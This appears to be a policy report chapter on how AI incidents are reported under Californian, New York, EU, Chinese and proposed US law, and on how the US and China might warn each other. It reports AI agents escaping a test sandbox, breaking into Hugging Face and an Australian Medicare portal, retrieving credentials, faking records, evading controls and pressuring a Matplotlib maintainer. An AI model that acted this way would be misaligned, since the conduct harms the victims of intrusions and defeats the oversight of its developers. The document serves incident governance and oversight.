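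Almost all of China's leading models are open-weight, and MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see pressure to restrict them as an underhand attempt to make China less competitive. A Chinese official who learned of a dangerous fault in one of these models would have to expect Americans to use any warning to argue for a ban. Bessent's conduct supports that expectation. On 12 November, two days after his speech about preventing misunderstandings, he publicly blamed a Chinese model for the refrigerator attacks without offering evidence.

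American developers also have reason to be nervous about their own government. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to Mythos and to Fable 5, a version with more safeguards that had been on sale for three days. Anthropic responded by withdrawing Fable 5 from the public. The government later lifted the order for Fable 5, but other companies could conclude that giving officials a reason to act is risky.

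### The distillation dispute

The best evidence of mistrust is a dispute about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. On 8 September 2026 three American agencies, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies of distilling American models since at least late 2024. They said the companies had extracted "billions of tokens", the small pieces of text that models process, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*.

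According to that article, the agencies said the Chinese government was potentially aware of the copying. The Straits Times' article on the proposed alert system reports that they called this likely. China rejected the accusation as "groundless".

Bessent said the same day that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins the AI race. At a congressional hearing in September, he called distillation "a polite scientific word for steal", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*, and described himself as the person who manages the AI relationship with China. On 20 September, 12 days after the accusation, he proposed the notification mechanism to Chinese officials.

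The dispute makes it harder to exchange the evidence that would make a notice believable. To show that an agent acted without orders, its developer would want to hand over long records of the agent's reasoning and actions, but those records are also excellent training material. An American company that thinks Chinese competitors have been stealing its models' answers will not want to send such records to Beijing. An expert both sides trusted could read them without taking a copy, much as the outside reviewers did at OpenAI's offices, but the two governments would first have to agree on the expert.

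A Chinese company may have more to hide. Before Anthropic exposed the forwarding, Moonshot could not have warned its customers without admitting to the fraudulent accounts. Any company that had copied a competitor's model would face a similar choice if explaining an accident honestly meant revealing how it had trained its own model.

If the American accusation is correct, there is also more reason to share news of failures. A model trained on another model's answers may pick up some of its faults along with its abilities. Chinese developers that copied American models would then especially need to hear about faults in the originals, and American officials would have reason to expect the same faults in Chinese models that anyone can download.

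### Where the interests overlap

The two governments' interests are closest when an agent is still causing damage, the victim has already noticed and the developer can stop it. The home government would benefit from sending a notice, because the victim's government is already wondering whether it is under attack. The first notice would only have to identify the intrusion and confirm that the developer was stopping the agent. It could leave out how the company had trained its model.

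Their interests differ most when the victim hasn't noticed the incident. The home government can then avoid embarrassment and legal trouble by saying nothing, as long as the victim never finds out. Yet this victim needs the warning most, as Services Australia did. A government might still report such a case if it thought the truth would come out anyway, since concealment makes an accident look much worse. It might also hope to hear about the other side's hidden accidents in return, but it couldn't easily tell whether the exchange was fair.

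Xiao thinks the most promising area for early cooperation is misuse by terrorists and criminals, ahead of malfunctions. This makes political sense, because both governments can condemn a criminal without admitting that one of their own companies made a mistake. For an incident channel, though, malfunctions may be a better place to start, because a developer has logs from its own agents but not from a copy of its model that a criminal has downloaded.

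The two sides have kept the channel separate from their dispute over computer chips, which probably helps. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that export controls on AI chips were not part of the September talks, although China has consistently wanted to discuss them. If warnings could be traded for chips, a government would have a reason to withhold one until it got a better offer.

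Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told The Straits Times that both countries could easily set up a notification mechanism, but questioned whether they would use it effectively. He also pointed out that the plan left out private companies. Most of the evidence a government would need for a notice is on those companies' servers, and American companies differ over how to deal with China. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst cited by The Next Web, says the leading laboratories take a harder line than the rest of the industry. Those laboratories also build the models whose failures China would most want to hear about.

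## How governments learn of incidents at their own companies

A government can warn others only about incidents it knows of, and it usually learns of them from the company responsible. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI contacted law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, but no AI law required it to. California, New York, the European Union and China have written reporting rules that could provide information for an incident channel between governments. The deadlines range from hours to weeks, and probably none of the rules would have covered the Medicare intrusion.

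### California and New York

California's SB 53 came into force on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which only the largest developers can afford. They have 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law's definitions, which Counsel Stack reprints, cover four events:

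- someone opens, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without permission, and a person dies or is injured as a result;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it doesn't count.

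"Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident could be a cyberattack that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight, so the legislators foresaw rogue agents, but only ones that cause harm on this scale.

The report can be brief. The law's reporting section, also on Counsel Stack, requires the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A large developer that breaks the law faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. For comparison, OpenAI was spending $1 million every two days on searching its own records in the autumn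 of 2026.

Officials have other sources besides the company's report. SB 53 lets members of the public report incidents and protects employees who disclose serious risks (Governor of California, 2025). Large developers must also send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. A summary could alert officials to a dangerous unreleased model, but it doesn't have to list past incidents.

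*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way of collecting evidence about AI's risks so that lawmakers can write better rules later. The law's fifteen-day reporting deadline is short enough for that but too long for a government trying to stop an AI agent.

New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report faster, within 72 hours. The governor signed its final version on 27 March 2026 and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, which predates the final amendments, says the 72 hours begin when a developer determines that an incident has occurred. A slow internal investigation could therefore postpone the deadline.

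The reports will go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services and contain the same four items as California's. The two laws also define catastrophic risk identically, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, so New York's shorter deadline won't mean that many smaller incidents are reported. The department has broad power to write detailed rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out, and could use it to settle doubtful cases. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Illinois has adopted a similar law.

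### Federal law and the AI Kill Switch Act

No U.S. federal law specifically requires AI developers to report incidents. In July 2026 lawmakers still could not agree on a federal framework, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026), and in September Mission Local reported that the country had no comprehensive AI law. In June President Trump signed an order that lets developers give the government up to 30 days' access to frontier models before release. That scheme is voluntary and concerns testing, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026).

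General federal rules on cyber incidents mainly cover victims. A 2022 law gives critical infrastructure companies 72 hours to report serious incidents affecting their own systems, but this requirement depends on a rule the government has repeatedly delayed. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. Neither requirement was designed for a company whose own AI agent has broken into someone else's computer.

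Officials can also question companies, but only once they know that something has happened. California's attorney general has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face hack, and members of Congress have demanded important records from OpenAI, though with little success, according to Mission Local.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to report a "covered incident" to the US secretary of homeland security within 15 days of learning of it. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July. It would also require these developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models, and let the secretary order them to do so after a serious incident. Penalties could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order.

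The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, sets much lower reporting thresholds than California's law. Developers would have to report an incident that caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. They would also have to report a model that sabotaged a shutdown instruction, hid its actions from monitoring or pursued a goal nobody intended, even if no harm followed.

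But these events count only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. The bill defines it as taking place in a controlled environment, so one could argue that the exemption ended when OpenAI's agents escaped from theirs. The bill does not define "structured testing", and a company could reasonably say that ExploitGym, OpenAI's hacking test, qualified. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. The drafters were therefore probably not thinking of such a case.

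Rep. Ted Lieu said on 6 August that Congress needed to pass the bill this year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, a member will have to reintroduce it.

### The European Union and China

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. A voluntary code of practice sets the deadlines. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the code allows two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. Other harms have longer limits, up to 15 days. OpenAI has signed the code, and companies that don't sign must show some other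 way of meeting the law. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

China's binding rules set the shortest deadlines, though they cover cyber incidents in general and have no category for AI. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour to report a "relatively major" incident, and most other network operators have had four. An incident qualifies if, for example, it leaks the personal information of a million people or causes direct losses of 5 million yuan (about $700,000). Fines under the Cybersecurity Law can reach 10 million yuan in the most serious cases.

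Separate Chinese guidelines from September 2025 do cover generative AI, but they are not binding. They sort incidents into ten categories, including cyberattacks that use AI, and four levels of severity. They also set out what a provider should do in each phase of China's emergency system: prevention, early warning, response and recovery. Zhang and colleagues think that Chinese rules still concentrate on harmful content and ordinary security problems and do too little about catastrophic risks.

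| Rule | Who reports | What they report | To whom, and how fast | Maximum penalty | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Death or injury from loss of control or misuse of weights; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | Office of Emergency Services, 15 days; an appropriate authority, 24 hours if lives are at risk | $1 million per violation | Yes |
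| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Largely the same as California | Department of Financial Services, 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | No, starts 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Death; serious harm to health, property, rights or the environment; disrupted infrastructure; serious cyber breaches (code) | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities; 2 to 15 days under the code | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Yes, though the code is voluntary |
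| China, cyber incident rules | Network operators in China | "Relatively major" or worse cyber incidents | Regulators or police, 1 to 4 hours | 10 million yuan | Yes |
| China, generative AI guidelines | Providers of AI services | Ten categories of incident | Advice on reporting and response | None | Issued, but not binding |
| US, AI Kill Switch Act | Developers earning $500 million or more from a covered model | Major harm, sabotage of shutdown, concealment or loss of control, outside testing | Secretary of homeland security, 15 days | $2 million a day | No, a bill |

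### Why nobody had to report the Medicare intrusion

The Medicare intrusion caused too little harm to require a report under any of the American or European rules. California's fourth category requires no injury, but it covers a model that deceives its own developer, whereas this agent got around an Australian agency's controls.

On 10 August Jonathan Snow, an official at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. OpenAI discovered the Medicare intrusion the next day. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. When thresholds exclude even a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, a state that receives no reports can't tell whether nothing serious has happened or a company has kept quiet.

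Testing exemptions vary more than the press coverage suggests. California's SB 53 excludes only deception, and only in an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED writes that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running at the time of the Hugging Face attack, but that evaluation, ExploitGym, was designed to elicit hacking. California could perhaps have argued that the agents deceived OpenAI by faking records and evading its controls, but it would also have had to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

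The EU law largely leaves out research and testing before a model goes on the market. OpenAI has described the model that entered the Medicare portal as experimental and never meant for release, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), so the law probably did not cover it. The Kill Switch Act might also miss it, because the act's definition of a covered company refers to technology that the company makes available to others, and nobody outside OpenAI could use this model.

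A Chinese developer in OpenAI's position would probably not have had to report the incident either. China's short reporting deadlines apply to incidents that damage the operator's own network, and this one damaged a government server abroad. The generative AI guidelines are meant for companies that provide a service, not for internal tests.

On 21 August, OpenAI called on California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Under the proposal, developers would monitor these models for conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise confidential information. The Medicare intrusion fits this description well. OpenAI already knew about the intrusion when it made the proposal, but did not write to Services Australia for almost three more weeks.

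California's legislative session ended on 31 August. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* covers some of the AI bills that the governor signed. Those bills include new rules for AI auditors but no change to SB 53's reporting duty.

### Late discovery

Suppose each deadline had applied to the Medicare intrusion. The agent entered on 18 June and OpenAI discovered this on 11 August. OpenAI itself said only "mid-August", so the discovery, and any deadline counted from it, could be a few days later.

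| Deadline | Report due by | Days since the agent entered |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours (most Chinese network operators) | 11 August | 54 |
| 72 hours (New York) | 14 August | 57 |
| 5 days (EU code, serious cyber breach) | 16 August | 59 |
| 15 days (California, Kill Switch Act) | 26 August | 69 |
| None (OpenAI's actual email to Services Australia) | 10 September | 84 |

Any of these deadlines would have required a report before OpenAI sent its email, but the longest delay came before OpenAI discovered the intrusion. Cutting California's deadline from 15 days to 72 hours would save 12 days. If OpenAI had noticed the intrusion within a week, a 15-day deadline would have required a report by 10 July, a month before OpenAI discovered what had happened. A duty to monitor agents, which OpenAI's proposal includes, could therefore speed up reporting more than a shorter deadline would.

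A reporting deadline that runs from discovery also favours a company that doesn't look hard for incidents. If OpenAI had not searched its old records, it would have had nothing to report and would have missed no deadline.

### Reports that stop at the home authority

None of these rules would have required anyone to tell Services Australia or the Australian government. SB 53 allows but doesn't require California's officials to pass reports to the state legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government. They must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The law doesn't list victims or foreign governments as recipients.

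In the United States, developers report incidents to state offices, but the federal government would send any warning to China. If a developer reported an out-of-control AI agent in Shanghai to a California office, a state official would have to decide to tell the federal government before it could warn China. China's system is more direct because provincial regulators must report major incidents to the national cyberspace authority within an hour. The central government would still have to decide whether to warn anyone abroad.

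SB 53's 24-hour rule might occasionally require a developer to tell a foreign authority about an incident. The developer must tell an authority that is "appropriate based on the nature of that incident", and the law doesn't say that it must be in California. If an AI agent disabled a hospital in Chile and put patients in imminent danger, the Chilean emergency services would seem appropriate. But the law doesn't mention foreign authorities, and the developer could tell its own local police instead.

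The victim couldn't look up a report either. SB 53 reports are exempt from public records requests, and even the versions legislators see may have trade secrets blacked out, according to CalMatters (2025). The state will publish anonymised totals once a year, with the first due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. A stolen password could be in use for months before those totals appear.

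Federal reporting would remove one step. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both let the state accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own, as the law firm Davis Polk notes in New York's case. Reports under the Kill Switch Act would go straight to a federal department. But that bill would keep the reports confidential, and it would require a company to notify only those who operate or use a model that the government has ordered the company to restrict. Services Australia was neither an operator nor a user, so the bill would not have required a company to notify it.

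### Early reports that turn out to be wrong

Companies have a reasonable argument for waiting. In the first days after an incident, investigators often don't know what happened, and a government that passed on a mistaken report could cause the kind of misunderstanding it wanted to prevent. Hugging Face, for example, guessed wrongly in its first notice about the model behind the break-in. A strict deadline might also make lawyers wary of letting engineers investigate an odd event, since whatever they found could trigger the deadline and later help a victim in court. Fisher Phillips calls New York's 72-hour deadline one of the most contentious points in the negotiations over the law.

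The Medicare case is poor evidence for waiting, though. OpenAI said it had spent its 30 days validating the facts, but its account still changed afterwards. According to IT-Online, a fuller statement on 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia*, added that the agent had run commands and retrieved credentials. The statement also said that agents had used an exposed access key to query a health reporting system in the state of Victoria, and that the company still didn't know how much of that information was meant to be accessible. Services Australia could have changed its passwords in August without knowing what had happened in Victoria.

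The usual answer is staged reporting, in which the developer sends a few facts quickly, marks what it doesn't yet know and corrects the report as it learns more. The EU code works this way, with updates at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. China's cyber rules let an operator report the basics first and explain the cause later, with a full analysis due within 30 days of dealing with the incident. California's short form would make a good first stage, but follow-up is optional, because a developer "may" amend its report when it learns more.

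In July GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, published an argument for a common 72-hour reporting window, modelled on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Its proposed definition of an incident covers autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm and behaviour outside intended limits, which is much broader than California's. That breadth could overwhelm a small office with trivial cases, since agents routinely take unwanted shortcuts. Unauthorised access to an outsider's system is a more practical trigger for reporting, because a regulator could easily read a short report on each of the 100-odd organisations that OpenAI had warned by late September.

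Staged reporting does less to ease companies' fear of investigating. The EU code helps by not treating a report as an admission of wrongdoing, and China's rules allow leniency for operators that took reasonable precautions and reported on time. Confidentiality also helps, but if it covers the whole report, it keeps the victim from learning that there is anything to fix. A regulator could keep the developer's analysis secret and still give the victim the date of the intrusion, the system involved and any passwords the agent took.

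## When to warn another government, and what the warning should say

A government that learns of an incident at one of its companies has to decide whether another government needs to know. A notification threshold is the agreed level of seriousness at which it must, or at least should, send a warning. The Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins would both fall below a threshold as high as California's. But a threshold low enough to include every odd login would produce so many warnings that the people receiving them would soon stop reading them.

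### False alarms and missed warnings

An unnecessary warning takes staff in the other country away from their work to search their systems, and makes them a little less likely to hurry next time. A missed warning can do far more harm, but only if the incident was serious. Suppose a needed warning saves *B* on average and an unnecessary one costs *C*. A warning is then worth sending if the chance it is needed exceeds *C* / (*B* + *C*). If *B* is $50 million and *C* is $1 million, this threshold is about 2%. A government following this rule should expect about 49 in 50 of its borderline warnings to be unnecessary.

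Governments need a rule that officials can apply to many incidents. Suppose officials hear of 1,000 incidents a year, 20 of which would do serious harm in the other country without a warning. The figures for each rule are invented.

| Warn about | Warnings sent | Unnecessary | Serious cases missed | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unauthorised access | 500 | 480 | 0 | $480 million |
| Access likely to spread or do damage | 100 | 82 | 2 | $182 million |
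| Confirmed serious harm | 15 | 3 | 8 | $403 million |

The middle rule is the cheapest here, but that depends on how much a false alarm costs. If a warning were a short form that a technician could check in an hour, and an unnecessary one cost $50,000, the lowest threshold would cost $24 million a year, less than either of the others. Governments can therefore use a low threshold for routine notices if they keep a higher one for urgent calls.

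### The nuclear accident convention

A reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Five months later, countries meeting at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna adopted a treaty, the *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (1986).

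A country must give notice of an accident that releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material if the release has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for safety in another country. This duty applies however much damage the accident does at home, and it covers facilities run by private companies under the country's jurisdiction as well as those run by the state.

The government must notify the countries at risk "forthwith", directly or through the agency. It must then promptly send whatever it has of the following:

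- the time, place and nature of the accident;
- the facility or activity involved;
- the assumed or established cause, and how the accident is likely to develop;
- the general characteristics of the release, such as its quantity and composition;
- the weather and water conditions that will carry it;
- the results of environmental monitoring;
- protective measures taken or planned outside the site;
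- how the release will probably behave over time.

A government can send a warning before it is sure of the cause. It sends updates as the emergency develops, answers follow-up questions promptly where it reasonably can, and keeps a contact point available at all hours. It may also report accidents that don't meet the threshold. Nuclear weapons are not on the list of covered activities, so reporting an accident with one is voluntary.

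The convention sets no deadline in hours and no radiation level at which a release becomes significant. The country responsible for the release decides whether it is significant, and that country has the most to hide. This would matter more for AI than it does for radiation, because a neighbour's instruments will pick up a large radiation release anyway. Services Australia had no comparable way to detect that an agent had been in its portal.

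### Four questions about a disease

The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 countries, offer a more specific test. According to the regulations' *Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events*, countries must always report smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, a new subtype of human influenza, and SARS. For other events, officials ask four questions:

1. Is the public health impact serious?
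2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to any two questions is yes, the country must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours, even if it hasn't confirmed the cause.

The fourth question means that a country may have to report an outbreak partly because others might overreact to it. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 quickly in November 2021, and many countries responded by stopping flights from southern Africa. A government thinking of reporting a fault in one of its AI models would worry about a similar response.

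The 24 hours start when officials finish assessing the event, so a slow assessment postpones the deadline. India, New Zealand and the United States proposed limiting the assessment to 48 hours (WHO, 2023). Countries did not add this limit to the notification article when they amended the regulations in 2024, but under an annex, each country should be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours. The two periods add up to three days. For diseases that Britain must always report, the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol* starts the 24 hours when a case is confirmed. Officials may talk to WHO earlier if they strongly suspect a case, which can reduce the delay.

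The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reprints the amended text, which the United States has rejected. Under that text, a country "should" (previously "may") keep WHO informed about events that don't require notice, especially when the country has too little information to answer the four questions. WHO normally doesn't make the information it receives generally available until, for example, it declares an international emergency.

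WHO can also act on reports from elsewhere. It must offer to help the country assess the event. If the country refuses and the risk is large enough, WHO should tell other governments what it knows. No organisation has this role for AI, so a government that kept quiet about an incident would face no such check.

### Eight criteria for AI

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) sets out a test for whether an AI incident needs an international response. Gomez, Ball and colleagues compared California's and the EU's AI rules with the systems used in fields such as public health, nuclear safety, aviation and finance. From these they drew eight criteria and arranged them in a flowchart with three possible results. "Escalate" means governments need to act together, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard"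 means no international response is needed.

The flowchart first asks whether AI was a cause and whether the incident is in scope. It then looks for three events that justify escalation before anyone has confirmed harm:

- a model has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- someone has taken the weights of a dangerous model, and nobody has confirmed that they are contained;
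- the developer cannot confirm that it is able to correct or stop its system.

These work like the four diseases that countries must always report.

The fourth criterion is whether the incident shares a cause with earlier ones, so that officials can assess several small incidents together. The time limit is about 30 days if the incidents share a technical component, 60 if they involve a similar way of using AI, and 90 if different models show the same behaviour. The fifth criterion is harm, rated on a five-level scale. Officials escalate incidents at level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic"). An incident below level 4 can still qualify if it is spreading across borders, has done permanent damage with effects abroad, or was a serious near miss that could happen to other developers' systems.

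The paper measures permanence with a number from 0 to 1, *D*, which is the share of the damage that nobody can undo. Officials estimate it separately for stopping the harm, regaining control of the system, repairing the system and repairing the effects on society. For example, if someone has poisoned a model's training data, blocking the source may be easy, but repairing the model means retraining it. Officials start from the worst value that fits the evidence and lower it as they learn more. The paper accepts some early false alarms because a government that wrongly dismisses an incident may lose its chance to respond.

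The researchers applied the criteria to ten documented incidents. They marked five for escalation and two for an alert, and discarded the other three. One of the alerts was for the agent that had tried to shame a Matplotlib maintainer into accepting its code.

Information was missing in nearly every case, most often because AI developers held it. But developers usually can't see what happens to victims, so if they only have to report confirmed harm, they may never learn that there is something to report. Public databases don't fill the gap, because most entries in the AI Incident Database appear weeks or months after the event, and when researchers checked, only 214 of more than 750 had structured notes on the harm. Even data from every developer would not have been enough to uncover one Russian influence campaign, because three of its four linked incidents left no meaningful trace in any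 developer's systems. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors were needed to connect the incidents.

The tests exposed weaknesses in the criteria. A wave of sexualised deepfakes that led to investigations in 12 jurisdictions did not reach level 4, and neither did the psychological harm linked to chatbots, which included reported deaths. Both escalated only because they crossed borders. But harm that continues everywhere at a low level would always meet the cross-border criterion, so the researchers suggest escalating only when such harm rises abnormally. A shorter account, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (Gomez and Machado, 2026), proposes adopting imperfect working definitions now and refining them through use.

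Other results are harder to defend. The flowchart excludes no field, yet the researchers discarded a military targeting system because military uses were out of scope. They also discarded a school shooting in Canada. OpenAI had closed the shooter's account over violent activity before the attack, without telling the police. A warning from an American company to Canadian police would seem to be what an international system is for. Most of the ten cases were prominent, so the tests show little about how many false alarms the criteria would produce in daily use.

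### The tests applied to Hugging Face and Medicare

An assessment depends on what officials know at the time. The natural date for assessing the Hugging Face break-in is 20 July, when OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. For the Medicare intrusion, it is 11 August, when OpenAI discovered the intrusion. The health questions need slight changes to fit AI, and some of the answers are debatable.

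| Health question, adapted to AI | Hugging Face, 20 July | Medicare portal, 11 August |
|---|---|---|
| Is the harm serious? | Yes: the agents had administrator-level access to several groups of servers | No: the site held only aggregate statistics |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Yes | Yes: the agent was doing ordinary research |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | Yes: nobody yet knew where else the agents had been | Yes: it had already reached another country |
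| Is there a significant risk of restrictions on AI products? | Possibly | Not yet: nobody in Australia knew |
| **Result** | Notify | Notify |

If OpenAI had told the US government about the Medicare intrusion at once, the health deadlines would have required a warning to Australia by 14 August, 27 days before OpenAI's email. But the test might not require a warning for a similar case today. After OpenAI's 100 or so warnings to other organisations, officials could hardly call another such intrusion unexpected, which would leave only one yes answer, too few to require a report.

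The Gomez criteria separate the two cases more sharply:

| Criterion | Hugging Face, 20 July | Medicare portal, 11 August |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Was AI a cause? | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Is it in scope? | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Is there an immediate trigger? | Arguably: the agents had got round earlier attempts to contain them and were inside OpenAI's own systems | No: the run was over |
| 4. Is it part of a pattern? | Yes: agents had taken over an OpenAI server earlier in July | Yes: the Hugging Face break-in began 21 days after this one |
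| 5a. Is there a recognised kind of harm? | Yes: loss of private data | Doubtful: the agent saw internal files but no personal records |
| 5b. Is the harm severe or catastrophic? | Probably not | No |
| 6. Does cross-border spread need an international response? | Perhaps an alert: both companies were American and could contain it themselves | Alone, no; together with Hugging Face, yes |
| 7. Is there permanent harm with effects abroad? | None known | None known |
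| 8. Was it a serious near miss? | Yes: an agent's change to Hugging Face's code could have reached users | Probably not |
| **Result** | Escalate under criterion 3, or otherwise alert | Discard alone, or escalate with Hugging Face |

The Medicare intrusion goes from the lowest result to the highest if officials group it with the Hugging Face break-in. Together they affected two countries, and criterion 6 escalates any confirmed harm, however small, in two or more jurisdictions. The higher result depends on counting access to a few internal files as harm, and on somebody knowing about both cases, which only OpenAI did on 11 August.

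An alert would be the most sensible result in the Medicare case. Gomez and colleagues say an alert is justified when the affected country lacks information or the legal power to make a foreign developer act, as Australia did. But in their written rule for criterion 6, they ask whether the country can cope and don't say how to use the answer.

### Thresholds for the United States and China

After President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Karson and Koh, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, published *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. The paper provisionally recommends a narrow, voluntary channel run by civilian agencies. It would carry technical facts about malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and misuse by groups other than governments. Regular exchanges between emergencies would keep it working.

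They define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system endangers life or property and which needs "an urgent large-scale response". This definition excludes slow problems, such as a model gradually becoming less reliable. It would also exclude the Medicare intrusion and probably the Hugging Face break-in, although governments could still share news of them through the channel as routine information.

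A voluntary channel is easier to agree on, because neither government can accuse the other of breaking a promise. Silence is also less alarming when notices aren't required. The drawback is that a government can keep quiet about the incidents that embarrass it most.

Karson and Koh would exclude attribution and clear cases of state attack from the channel. That avoids arguments, but a government that has just found an intruder wants to know above all whose agent it was and whether anyone sent it. Admitting in a notice that an American company's agent was responsible is already a form of attribution. The channel should at least let a government identify its own side's systems, even if it may not use the channel to accuse the other side.

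American officials have been vaguer. The Straits Times reports that Bessent proposed notices of incidents that could threaten national security but did not explain how this would work. Each government could decide for itself which incidents fit that description.

Three analysts who spoke to VOA gave more concrete triggers. Paul Triolo thought a likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Both 2026 cases would have met this criterion if the victims had been in China. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Neither case caused harm that serious. His colleague Melanie Sisson said news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems, or similarly critical infrastructure,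 should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

A channel could use all three thresholds. Unauthorised access would lead to a short written notice, a hospital shutdown would lead to an immediate call between duty officers, and a threat to nuclear command would lead to a call between leaders. The low threshold would then apply only to written notices, which take the least effort. Triolo pointed out that the governments would still have to agree on the thresholds, and that each would first need a domestic system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents.

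### A model notice

Most of the nuclear convention's list also applies to AI. A warning should identify the AI system and the company running it in place of the facility, and describe what the agent did in place of the release. The recipient also needs to know about shared passwords or software through which the harm could spread, which replace the weather on the list.

Karson and Koh suggest basing a standard form on existing work, including the OECD's reporting framework and the AI Incident Database. Those were designed mainly for recording and comparing incidents, so a first notice should be much shorter. In the invented case of the Californian agent that overloads a Chilean hospital group's booking system, the United States could send Chile something like this:

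| Item | What the notice says | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| System involved | An AI agent that a named Californian company was testing on rented servers in Finland. The company says nobody told it to enter private systems and is preserving its instructions and logs. | The model's design and training, and the full logs |
| Time | 3 March, 14:10 to 16:40 UTC | Nothing |
| Targets | The hospital group's booking system. Other customers of the same Brazilian supplier may have lost service. | Patients' data and the other customers' names |
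| Has it stopped? | Yes. The company shut the agent down at 16:40 and has isolated the copied records. It is still checking for similar runs. | How the company monitors its agents |
| Signs to look for | Logins to one staff account from a listed set of Finnish addresses, followed by thousands of requests a minute | The password, which only the hospital group receives |
| What to do now | Disable the account, keep the server's records and check for later logins | Nothing |
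| What is uncertain | The agent probably found the password online. Nobody knows whether anyone else has used it. | Guesses about blame |
| Contact | A named duty officer with a telephone answered day and night, a case number and an engineer at the company | Staff who are not involved |
| Next update | Within 24 hours, or sooner if the agent's activity resumes | Nothing |

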